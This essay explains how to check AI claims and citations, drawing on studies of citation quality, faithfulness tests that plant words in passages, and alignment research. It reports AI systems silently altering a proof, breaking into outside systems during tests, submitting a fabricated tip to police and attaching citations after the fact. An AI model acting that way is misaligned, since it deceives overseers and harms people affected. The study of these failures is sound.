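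Finally, a correct formal proof does not show that the written proof is correct. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a bad argument for a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to put it into Lean, the chatbot corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid proof.

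Bastounis and colleagues found a similar gap in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives, but the Lean version requires five, so it is weaker. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true. But a mathematician who wants to use the paper's stronger estimate elsewhere has to check it in the ordinary way.

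### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

Verification can be nearly as decisive for a historical claim. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that computers use to sign data securely. Each curve came from a "seed", a string of 160 bits that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without explanation. Some people suspected the NSA of choosing seeds that produced curves it could break. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available story was that Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, had made the seeds from a joke phrase like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Anthropic's model Claude gave a different account, in which the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started with the clock time.

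*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes how Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, was able to check it himself by writing his own program to repeat the procedure. Starting the generator at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997 and taking the 1,842nd candidate gives the published seed for P-256, one of the NIST curves. The other seeds on his list have similarly exact times and positions.

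By a rough calculation, if the account were false, the chance of matching even one published seed by accident would be less than one in 10³⁶. There are about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and no seed on Valsorda's list comes later than the 7,026th candidate, so the procedure could have produced at most about 440 billion seeds within those limits, out of roughly 10⁴⁸ possible strings. With a likelihood ratio that large, it makes no practical difference whether Claude is usually right about cryptography.

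The match alone doesn't rule out an NSA backdoor. About half the valid seeds that the procedure generates never appeared in the standards, and Valsorda has no good explanation for the gaps. Someone could in principle have picked a convenient starting time. He therefore argues separately that there is no backdoor. Even if the NSA could choose any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had about 30 bits of freedom, or roughly a billion options. A hypothetical attack that the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described in 2017 would have used 70 bits, about a trillion times as many options. Practitioners had no serious concerns about the curves even before Claude's discovery, though the suspicion appealed to many non-specialists.

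### Unopened citations

Solinas also gave an account of where the seeds came from, and he was in an excellent position to know. But nobody managed to reproduce a seed from a phrase, so people who believed him were relying on his memory. If Anthropic had announced only that the seeds were timestamps, without giving the times, readers would have had to rely on Claude in much the same way.

The same is true of any citation the overseer has not opened. "Log 4417, line 212, records a failed test" is another claim by the system that reported the fault. The manager should discount it according to the system's record on citations. That record may be worse than its record on faults, because a system can be right about a fault and name the wrong line. Researchers have measured how often AI citations fail, but she needs the rate for this system and this kind of log.

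At the plant where every flag has a citation, her probability of a fault should stay at 67% until she or someone else checks the source of a new flag. The reviewer would find support for about 93 of the 135 flags, or 69%. Opening the source therefore has a 69% chance of raising the probability of a fault to 95%, and a 31% chance of lowering it to 4%. The weighted average of those two results is 67%, the same as before the check, so she can't treat an unopened source as supporting the flag just because the reviewer usually finds support.

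### When several systems agree

A manager who can't open the source might ask two more AI systems to read the log. If all three flag a fault and their errors are independent, each flag multiplies the odds by 18, so the odds become 1/9 × 18 × 18 × 18 = 648 and the probability of a fault is 99.8%. But if the three are copies of one system and share every error, the second and third flags were certain once the first had appeared. Those two flags each have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability stays at 67%.

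Even partial copying greatly weakens the evidence from a second system's agreement. Suppose the second system repeats the first one's answer half the time and otherwise judges the log independently. After a first flag, it will flag 95% of faulty logs and 52.5% of sound ones. Its agreement then has a ratio of 1.8 instead of 18, and raises the probability of a fault to 78%, compared with 97% for a fully independent system. Different brand names do not guarantee independence, and several research agents running on one model can easily share a mistake. The manager can roughly gauge independence by running the second system on the 45 sound logs that the first wrongly flagged. An independent system should flag only two or three of them. If the second system flags 40, its agreement adds almost no evidence.

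The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann study reports of this kind in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their model a witness is either reliable, and reports the truth, or unreliable, and answers at random without regard to it. The person listening doesn't know which. If r is the probability that the witness is reliable and a is the chance that an unreliable witness says yes, a yes has the likelihood ratio

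(r + a(1 − r)) / (a(1 − r)).

The safety logs fit this formula exactly if the system reads 85% of them perfectly and flags a third of the rest at random. The ratio is then 0.90/0.05 = 18, as before. Because faults are rare, a flag also gives the manager some reason to doubt the system. Of the 135 flags, 85 come from logs the system read properly and 50 from logs where it was guessing, so a flag lowers the probability that the system read that log properly from 85% to 63%. An independent second flag would restore much of the lost trust.

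Bovens and Hartmann also find that two matching reports from a single witness can sometimes support a claim better than one report each from two independent witnesses. Suppose a witness has only a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable witness says yes 30% of the time. Two yeses from the same witness have a combined likelihood ratio of about 3.8, compared with about 3.4 for one yes from each of two such witnesses. Repeating an answer is a sign of reliability because a witness who answers at random would often give a different answer the second time.

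That reasoning would be a poor reason to run one AI system repeatedly on the same log. It assumes that an unreliable witness makes a new guess each time, but a system that mistakes a maintenance code for a failure will probably make the same mistake on every run. Its consistency is then not evidence that it is right, and the manager would learn more by asking an engineer to read the log.

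## Checking the sources behind an AI claim

An engineer who agrees to read the log behind an alarm report has to find it first. The log may be missing, or it may record a test that the alarm passed. Even if it does record a failure, something else may have prompted the system's report, or someone may have edited the file since the test. An overseer can look for these problems by asking five questions, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive:

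- Does the source exist?
- Is it the right kind of source for the question?
- Does it support the claim?
- Did the system use it to reach the claim?
- Is it unaltered, and independent of the claim?

### Does the source exist?

The manager can open the link, or look up the file name in the plant's records, and compare the title, author and date with the citation. This takes seconds, and a program can do it for every citation. A citation usually fails this check because the link is dead, the file name matches nothing, or the document has a different title.

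A dead link does not prove that the system invented the source. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, studied citations from ten AI models that search the web. Depending on the model, 2.1% to 15.5% of citations led to pages that were no longer available. One model cited the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment at an address that the government had shut down months earlier. Anyone who looked for another copy would have found that the citation was to a real and authoritative source.

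Automatic checks also fail on pages that a person could open. The program Seo and colleagues used to collect the cited pages retrieved only 58.3% of 396,670 distinct addresses, largely because many websites block such programs and some documents were in formats it could not handle. A company that treated every failed download as an invented source would often be wrong.

### Is it the right kind of source?

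A working link may still lead to a page that is unreliable on the question at hand. Recognizing such a page requires some knowledge of the field, so this check is harder than clicking a link. Readers may not be able to tell from the answer alone that its source is poor. When Seo and colleagues asked ten models about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten reached the same conclusion, but some cited the US National Institutes of Health and others cited marketing blogs.

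That question was one of 11,200 that the researchers took from 28 Stack Exchange communities, question-and-answer sites on subjects such as medicine, law, cooking and programming. They sent each question to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity, with instructions that did not ask for any particular kind of source. The resulting dataset, CITETRACE, contains 761,495 citations that the researchers could compare with the text of the cited page.

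The researchers scored suitability using a grid of ten subject areas and six kinds of publisher, with a score from 1 to 5 in each cell. A wiki or forum scores 1 for medicine but 5 for software, where programmers treat sites like Stack Overflow as a standard reference. A hundred specialists, ten for each subject, rated the cells independently, and their ratings were close to the researchers' scores. An AI judge then assigned each cited page to a cell, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure.

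By this measure, 27.1% of citations came from unsuitable sources. The rate was 38.3% in medicine, law and finance, where bad information can do the most harm, and 21.1% in other subjects. Blogs and social media supplied 29.2% of all citations, and research papers only 8.8%. Seo and colleagues also scored whether a page's purpose suited the question. An advertisement cited in answer to a factual question would fail this test, for example. Only 5.1% of citations failed it.

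The grid is useful for comparing how systems choose sources over thousands of citations, but it's a crude guide to any single page. It gives a cardiologist's blog the same score as a supplement seller's, and an outdated official page the same score as a current one.

In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) had people judge the individual pages instead. They tested Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers the public's questions about the European Union, before its relaunch ahead of a referendum on resuming accession talks. An AI system answered 287 questions twice, once by searching the web and once from the service's archive of expert-written articles. Reviewers examined 187 of the web answers and objected to at least one cited source in 65 of them, or 35%. They made 110 objections to web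 sources, calling the source untrustworthy in 87 cases and irrelevant in 23. In their comments, they most often criticized partisan outlets, opinion pieces, and second-hand reports cited where a primary source existed.

The reviewers, described in the study as domain experts, were five social science students, one of them an undergraduate, chosen for their background in European affairs. Only 40 of the study's 128 objections, which include those to archive articles, concerned answers that more than one reviewer had scored. Two reviewers independently objected to a source on only six answers. Other reviewers might have judged the sources differently, particularly on such a divisive political question. The 35% is also a share of answers. The reviewers objected to only about 10% of the individual sources.

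Each review cost about €10.45. Web answers cited 5.8 sources on average, so the cost per source was less than €2, including the time spent scoring the answer. A public service could afford to review a sample of its answers this way, but not all of them.

Reviewing only the answers would have missed much of the problem. Answers with a source that reviewers objected to were not significantly worse at addressing the question, staying within its scope or reading well in Icelandic. But reviewers considered only 47% of them publishable with minor edits, compared with 81% of the other answers, so a careful editor would have noticed some of the problem.

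In a separate experiment, Einarsson and colleagues added a list of trusted websites to the system's instructions, which raised the share of citations from listed sites only from 12% to 21%. Lists of websites are also too coarse. Vísir, a mainstream Icelandic news site, drew eight objections, but every page that reviewers called untrustworthy was an opinion piece by a member of the public rather than the newsroom's work.

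Restricting the system to the archive worked better. Reviewers could object to archive articles only for being out of date, and did so in 6% of the answers they examined. However, nobody had updated the archive since 2013, and reviewers judged that only 48.5% of the archive answers addressed the question, compared with 91.5% of the web answers. When the archive lacked the material, the system usually declined to answer, which an overseer may well prefer to an answer from a partisan blog.

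### Does it support the claim?

A citation supports a claim if a reader can find the claim in the cited source. To check this, the reader reads the passage and compares it with the claim, especially the numbers, dates and qualifications. This takes a minute for a line in a log and perhaps an afternoon for a long technical report.

Support comes in degrees, and CITETRACE uses a five-level rubric. Suppose the cited log contains the line "Alarm 12 silent in low-voltage test; cable may be loose". The levels would then look like this:

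| Level | The system's sentence | Problem | Counted as a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, supported | Alarm 12 was silent in a low-voltage test. | None | No |
| 4, amplified | Alarm 12 was silent in a test. | Omits an important qualification | No |
| 3, contradicted | Alarm 12 was silent because its cable was loose. | Presents a possibility as a fact | No |
| 2, misattributed | The plant maintains its alarms badly. | The log has only a slight bearing on this | Yes |
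| 1, fabricated | The sprinkler pump has failed. | Nothing in the log concerns the pump | Yes |

Seo and colleagues found that 30.6% of citations fell into the two lowest levels, with 24.5% in the lowest. They describe these citations as distorting their sources, but in most cases the cited page simply does not contain the claim, which may still be true. The sentence "Alarm 12 sounded in the low-voltage test" reverses its source, so it would count as contradicted and therefore not as a failure. The safety manager should use a stricter cutoff, since a reversed test result could be the most dangerous mistake.

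The AI judge that assigned these levels was gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Seo and colleagues compared its verdicts on 200 citations with those of three people. Its agreement with the majority was 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is good, but the same model judged all the citations, so any bias it has affects every figure. The researchers put more weight on their comparisons between models than on the absolute rates.

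Even the comparisons between providers may not be entirely fair. Anthropic and Google supply the exact passage that goes with a citation. For the other three providers, the researchers took two sentences around each citation mark. If one of those sentences had nothing to do with the source, it could make the provider look worse than it is.

Models that did well on support often did badly on suitability, and no model did well on both. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources for only 8.0% of its citations, but 42.3% failed on support. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, 30.1% of sources were unsuitable and 12.3% of citations failed on support. Only about 47% of all citations passed on support, suitability and purpose together, a figure calculated from the overlaps that Seo and colleagues report.

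Models from the same provider had similar results. Differences between providers account for 88% of the variation in support and 96% of the variation in suitability, which suggests that the search engine behind a model matters more than the model's size. The study covered only five providers, so there is little independent evidence for the trade-off between support and suitability, and the researchers warn that the rankings could change within months. Still, a company unhappy with its system's sources probably won't solve the problem by buying a larger model from the same provider. A reasoning model may improve support. Perplexity's reasoning model failed on 18.0% of citations, compared with 34.1% for its standard model, but both chose similar kinds of sources.

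An answer with many citations is likely to contain at least one bad one. The share of answers with any kind of failure ranged from 71.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave about five citations per answer, to 96.1% for a Grok model that gave nine. The paper gives two figures for how many users meet a misleading citation: up to 96% in its summary and 90% in its introduction. The detailed results match the higher figure, but both are shares of answers, since the study had no users. One bad citation among nine does not necessarily make the answer wrong.

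Cheaper programs can also score how well a source supports a claim, but they are unreliable on kinds of material they haven't been tested on. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compared eight of them with human judgments. One program, trained to judge whether one text implies another, ranked a supported claim above an unsupported one 90% of the time when the claims were short. On a set of long answers, it did so only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing, while a program that measures similarity of wording reached 91%. Length alone doesn't explain the drop, because the first program was the best of the eight on a different set of long answers.

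A language model used as a judge avoided such collapses, but it cost about 100 times as much and sometimes gave a different verdict when rerun. Before the plant relies on any automatic checker, an engineer should label a few hundred of the plant's citations by hand and measure how often the checker's results match those labels.

### Did the system use it?

A citation is faithful if the system used the cited source to reach the claim and did not attach it afterwards. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguished faithfulness from whether the source supports the claim, and called attaching a source afterwards "post-rationalization". In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

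If the manager only needs to know whether the alarm failed, a log that records the failure is enough, even if the system never used it. An unused source can actually be worth more. If the system reached its conclusion some other way, its report and the log may be two separate pieces of evidence, whereas a report that merely repeats the log adds nothing once she has read the log. (This advantage shrinks if the system went looking for a document that agreed with it.)

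Faithfulness matters when she wants to predict what the system will do next, or must rely on parts of its analysis that she cannot check. Suppose the system bases its claim that alarm 12 has failed on how often older reports mentioned that alarm, and then attaches today's log. It may keep reporting failures after an engineer repairs the alarm.

Reading the source cannot reveal whether the model actually used it, because a source can fully support a claim that the model drew from elsewhere. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) refined a test for this devised by Wallat and colleagues. They give a model a question and five numbered passages, and tell it to end every sentence of its answer with a citation to one of them. They then copy four consecutive words from the answer into a passage the model did not cite, and run the model again with everything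 else unchanged. If the citation moves to the altered passage, the model was apparently matching words rather than reporting where it had found the answer.

In one case, the model was asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon's summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

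To measure how much the planted words matter, one also has to know how often the model would have cited that passage without them. Khan and Bhuyan therefore added a control with no planting:

effect of planting = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted).

In their main test, the second term is zero by design, because without the four words the model receives exactly its original input, and the researchers had picked a passage that it did not cite for that sentence. In another version, they planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, and looked for that passage anywhere among the new citations. It appeared in 100% of cases without the planted words and in 79% to 90% with them, so the second figure is less alarming than it looks on its own.

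The main test moved 14.0% of citations on NQ, 14.8% on HAGRID and 9.1% on a third set, all of which use questions with answers in Wikipedia. It moved only 2.9% on RAGTruth, which uses other web pages and has longer answers. Khan and Bhuyan can't say which of those differences matters, but the gap is too large to assume that a rate measured on Wikipedia also holds for alarm logs.

They also tested whether training a model to answer correctly teaches it to cite faithfully. They compared the original model with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding correct final answers. None was detectably more faithful, and one was 3 percentage points worse on RAGTruth. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of 7 points but could have missed a smaller one. The result is not surprising, because an agent that answered correctly but cited the wrong passage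 would still have received the full reward.

All four models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and they worked from five fixed passages. The three agents had learned to run their own searches, so they may behave differently when allowed to search. A moved citation may also be legitimate, because the altered passage contains part of the answer once the researchers have planted the words. A model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this was the case. A citation that doesn't move also doesn't prove that the model used the passage.

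Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied what happens inside a model to make it add or omit a citation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct questions such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other to see which parts affected citation. Citation depended heavily on whether the same name, such as Uganda, appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences.

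This suggests that the process the model uses to select citations may be partly separate from the one that produces the answer, which would explain why a few planted words can trigger a citation. But van Dort and Heuss studied one small model with one document at a time and did not trace how it produces answers, so they could not establish how much the two processes overlap.

Planting is cheap for anyone who controls what the system reads. Khan and Bhuyan ran all their experiments on free computing services. Planting is much harder with a commercial search product, because the customer usually cannot edit the pages it retrieves.

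The plant manager could try a simpler test by copying the log, changing the failed result to a pass, and running the system on the copy. If the system still reports a failure and cites the altered line, it did not get the failure from that line. If the report changes, the line affected it, though other files may have too.

### Has anyone altered it, and does it depend on the claim?

A digital signature can show whether a file has changed. The plant's test equipment computes a short fingerprint of each log and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the secret key signed exactly this file, and changing a single character makes the check fail. The C2PA standard uses signatures to attach information about a file's origin and editing history, and Einarsson and colleagues suggest it as one way for public services to show where their material came from.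 Checking a signature takes a fraction of a second, but giving every device a key and keeping the keys secret is harder.

A valid signature on a log shows which key signed it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the result is true. If the microphone that detects the alarm is broken, the equipment will still put a valid signature on a false result. A missing signature is suspicious only if the equipment normally signs its logs.

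An AI company can watermark text by making its model choose words in a slightly unusual statistical pattern, which a detector can later recognize. In *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text*, a policy memo, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) warns that people can remove the pattern by paraphrasing the text, or imitate it to make human writing look like a machine's. FAS therefore proposes also searching the internet for exact matches, which may reveal where a passage came from or how widely people have copied it. A watermark is at best evidence that a model wrote the words, and it would be the same on an accurate summary of a log as on an invented one.

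An execution log records what a system did and in what order, such as which files it opened before it wrote its report. If the system cites log 4417 but never opened it during that task, the citation is probably unfaithful. If it did open the file, the execution log doesn't show that the contents influenced the report. The execution log may also show files that the system read but did not cite. The plant should keep the execution log where the system cannot edit it.

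Reading execution logs can be a huge task. After Claude models broke into outside computer systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' activity and found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. The wider search found no further incidents as serious, but the first search shows that a complete record is little help if nobody checks the relevant part.

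The hardest problem to detect is a source that comes from the claim itself. Suppose the system reports that alarm 12 has failed, a clerk copies the report into the maintenance register, and a week later the system cites the register as evidence. The register exists, is a suitable source, and supports the claim. The system used it and nobody has altered it, but it adds no evidence. To discover this, the manager has to trace each entry back to something that does not depend on the system, such as an engineer's test, which can take hours. The clearest warning sign is a source that is more recent than the claim it supports.

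The same thing can happen on the web, where anyone can plant a source. Einarsson and colleagues mention a journalist who put a made-up claim on a personal page and saw mainstream AI assistants repeat it as fact within a day. Their own study may have had a loop too. They based their test questions on material from an Icelandic fact-checking site that uses AI, and used the site's ratings to tell the system which sources to prefer. They say they used the site only as a guide to sources, never as content for answers, but the web answers cited it 84 times, more than any other site.

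Sometimes the person receiving a claim doesn't know that an AI system made it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, 2026, it submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. The headline of Sinkewicz (2026), *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account*, describes the tip's contents. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, nearly twelve weeks later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them.

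Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form among several kinds of unintended action, and describes the cases as having "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair for this tip, but neither the company's report nor the police report explains why it ended up as spam, so a similar tip might reach a detective.

A watermark might have revealed that a model wrote the tip, if the police had a detector. But a real witness might also use AI to write to the police, perhaps because their English is poor, so police who discarded every watermarked tip could lose a true one. A signature would have shown only that nobody had changed the text since Claude sent it. A detective would still have had to find out whether there was a witness and whether anything else confirmed the story.

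## Measuring a system's record and applying it to new claims

If AI systems often sent tips to the police, detectives could follow up a sample of them and count how many were true. The safety manager can do the same with reports about alarms. In the earlier example, a flag raised the probability of a fault from 10% to 67%, but she could calculate this only because engineers had checked 1,000 logs by hand and counted the system's mistakes. To get figures of that kind for her own plant, she should:

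1. Define the kind of claim.
2. Choose the claims to check at random.
3. Establish the ground truth without relying on the system.
4. Count false alarms and misses separately.
5. Compare the system's stated confidence with its results.
6. Work out how uncertain the figures are.
7. Start again when the model or its setting changes.

### Which past claims to count

The manager should write down which reports count before seeing any results. Otherwise she or the supplier could try several definitions and keep the one with the best score. "The system states that a named alarm failed a scheduled test, citing that test's log" is clear enough for two engineers to agree on which reports belong. "Reports about alarms" is too vague, because it could include forecasts and remarks about maintenance.

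A narrow reference class resembles today's claim more closely but contains fewer checked claims, which is how the generality problem appears in practice. The plant's system was right in both of its reports about the oldest alarms in the east wing, but that record is almost worthless because a system that was wrong three-quarters of the time would still get both right about 6% of the time. If its 40% success rate for that model across the whole plant comes from 50 reports, the true rate is probably between 28% and 54%. That range is wide but clearly below the 80% for failed alarms in general, so the manager should not use the higher figure.

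She can still make some use of the two east-wing reports. One method is to treat the 40% as ten earlier reports, four of them right, and then add the two new ones, both right, for six out of twelve, or 50%. The number ten is a judgment about how much accuracy differs between parts of the plant. If the system does about equally well in every wing, she should choose a larger number, which would give the two reports even less weight.

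### Sampling and checking

The company probably has a file of past reports that engineers followed up, but the engineers likely chose the ones that worried them or were easy to reach. A random sample avoids this bias. It should also include logs that the system did not flag, since a missed fault never produces a report.

Suppose the system reads 10,000 logs in a year and flags 1,350. Engineers check 200 flagged logs at random and find that 134 contain a fault. They also check 400 of the 8,650 unflagged logs and find 5 faults. If these rates hold for the whole year, the system caught about 905 faults and missed about 108, so it catches roughly 89%. But the estimate of the misses depends on only five logs. The true number could easily be anywhere from 35 to 250, so the system may catch as many as 96% of faults or as few as 78%. If the manager cares most about misses, she should spend more of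 the engineers' time on unflagged logs.

The engineers should read each log before they see the system's answer, because otherwise they may talk themselves into agreeing with it. The engineers also make mistakes. If they misread 2% of logs, the system misreads 0.5%, and the mistakes are unrelated, the two will disagree on about 2.5% of logs. A manager who assumed that the engineers were always right would put the system's error rate at 2.5%, five times the true rate. If the system learned from the engineers' old readings, it will seem more accurate than it is, because the mistakes they share will never show up as disagreements. Someone can settle a disagreement about whether an alarm works by triggering it, preferably before anyone repairs it.

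To test calibration, the manager groups the checked reports by the confidence the system gave. Suppose it gave 100 of them 90% confidence, and 72 were right. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 62% and 80%, so the system is overconfident, and she should read its "90%" as closer to 72%. If there were only ten such reports and seven were right, she couldn't conclude much, because a perfectly calibrated system would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time.

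Sampling error also affects calculations based on these figures. The likelihood ratio of 18 for a flag came from only 100 faulty logs and 900 sound ones. With samples of that size, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 24. If 10% of logs contain a fault, the probability that a flagged log contains one is between 60% and 73%. That range is narrow enough to decide whether to send an engineer.

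### What a perfect score can show

Now suppose the engineers check 300 random reports and find no errors. If the system's true error rate were p, the chance of a clean run this long would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At an error rate of 1% that chance is 4.9%, so a rate above 1% would make the result quite surprising. For any number of checks n, the chance of a clean run falls to 5% when

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

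because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: no errors in n checks leaves an error rate of up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The true rate may be far lower, but n checks are too few to show it.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean checks needed | Work at ten minutes per check |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 10 hours |
| 1% | 300 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 hours |
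| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 hours |

The checks in the last row would take one engineer about two and a half years, and a single error would push the upper limit above the target. One error in 300 checks raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000 despite one error, the company would need about 47,000 checks. A supplier who advertises an error rate of 1 in 10,000 has therefore either checked tens of thousands of claims or based the figure on something other than a count.

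The rule assumes that each check gives separate information. If the 300 reports concern only 30 alarms, each repeating the same fault ten times, they give little more information than 30 checks, and the upper limit is closer to 10%. The rule also assumes that future claims will have the same mix as the sample.

### A record belongs to one task, one model and one setting

The mix of tasks in a system's record can affect its success rate more than its ability does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how well coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs, do the company's own research work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the agents succeed at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves finished models. With equal numbers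 of each, their overall success rate would be 52%. With nine monitoring tasks for every code-writing task, it would be 74%, even though the agents had not improved.

Success here means finishing without human help, which is a little different from making a true report. It's also not obvious that 79% is a good score. The word "ace" in the title of Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, is generous for a monitor that fails about one time in five, at least if nobody else is watching the run.

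Success rates also vary with task length. EconoTimes reports that in October the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. An overseer still using the March record in October would have underestimated the agents' success rates by half or more. New versions can also be worse at particular tasks, so using an old record can lead an overseer to overestimate a system as well as underestimate it.

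Even the same model may behave differently when it works with other agents. An agent that rarely takes shortcuts alone might start to after seeing a teammate's shortcut accepted, and might keep taking them on new tasks. A company that tests its log reader alone and then puts it in a team of agents has therefore measured a different system from the one it uses. The agents' errors may also stop being independent if one accepted shortcut affects every agent that sees it.

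After such a change, the plant can run the new model on the 1,000 logs whose answers the engineers already know, which takes minutes. If the old and new models disagree on 40 of them, the manager can check those 40 to see which kinds of mistake have disappeared and which are new. This works only if the new model wasn't trained on those logs and their answers, so the company should keep them from the supplier. The manager also needs some fresh logs, because the plant may have changed since the engineers chose the old ones.

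### Systems that outgrow their tests

A stored set of test questions eventually becomes too easy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model completes tasks of that length half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could already do nearly all the tasks, so the estimate depends heavily on the few it failed. METR also had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had guessed how long a person would take instead of paying someone to do the work.

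METR has since added longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure. Longer tasks don't solve the problem of measuring work whose success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of such work. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, which they did less well than people. In both tests the ground truth was human opinion, so if a model ever judged arguments better than its human graders, some of its best answers would be marked wrong.

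Outsiders may not be able to see the evidence behind a measurement. METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying its release could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that it had relied on redacted material. Readers then have to ask how good METR's earlier assessments were, much as the manager has to ask about her system's record.

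### When nobody can check the answer

A track record is hardest to apply when it comes from one kind of claim and the decision depends on another. Suppose the plant's system has made 300 reports about logs that were checked and found correct. The manager now asks it whether the alarms would give enough warning in a fire, and she can't set fire to the plant to check the answer. If a fifth of the claims she relies on are of this kind, and the system gets 1% of the rest wrong, its overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8%, and checking another 3,000 logs would hardly narrow that range.

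AI companies face a version of this problem with much higher stakes. They hope to use AI agents for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that such research could persuade a company that a dangerous model is safe, even if the agents doing it are not trying to deceive anyone. The paper describes a hypothetical series of agents in which each helps to judge whether its successor is "scheming", or covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The research is meant to produce an overall safety assessment, which is a calibrated probability that the next agent is not scheming.

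Bowkis and colleagues start by distinguishing crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, like proving a theorem, has clear success criteria that experts agree on. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, since most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to define one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light traveled through an invisible medium called the ether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea.

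Judging whether an AI system is safe involves fuzzy tasks of this kind. Researchers can't test a possibly dangerous model by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. They must then judge how well the results apply to the model they care about, with no known answers to check that judgment against. Physicists had time to correct their mistake about the ether, but a company may discover its mistake only after releasing the model.

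Bowkis and colleagues then argue that the remaining errors will be concentrated where reviewers are least likely to notice them. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which discourages the errors people catch but not the ones they miss. In a made-up example, an agent's reports contain 80 arithmetic mistakes and 20 bad assumptions. A reviewer catches 90% of the arithmetic mistakes but only 10% of the bad assumptions, so she finds 74 of the 100 errors. If training then removes each kind of error at the rate she catches it, 8 arithmetic mistakes and 18 bad assumptions remain, and she finds only 9 of those 26.

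| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the reports | 100 | 26 |
| Errors the reviewer finds | 74 | 9 |
| Errors she misses | 26 | 17 |

The reports have improved, but the errors she finds have fallen by 88% and the errors she misses by only 35%. If she estimates the system's reliability from the errors she finds, she will think it has improved much more than it has.

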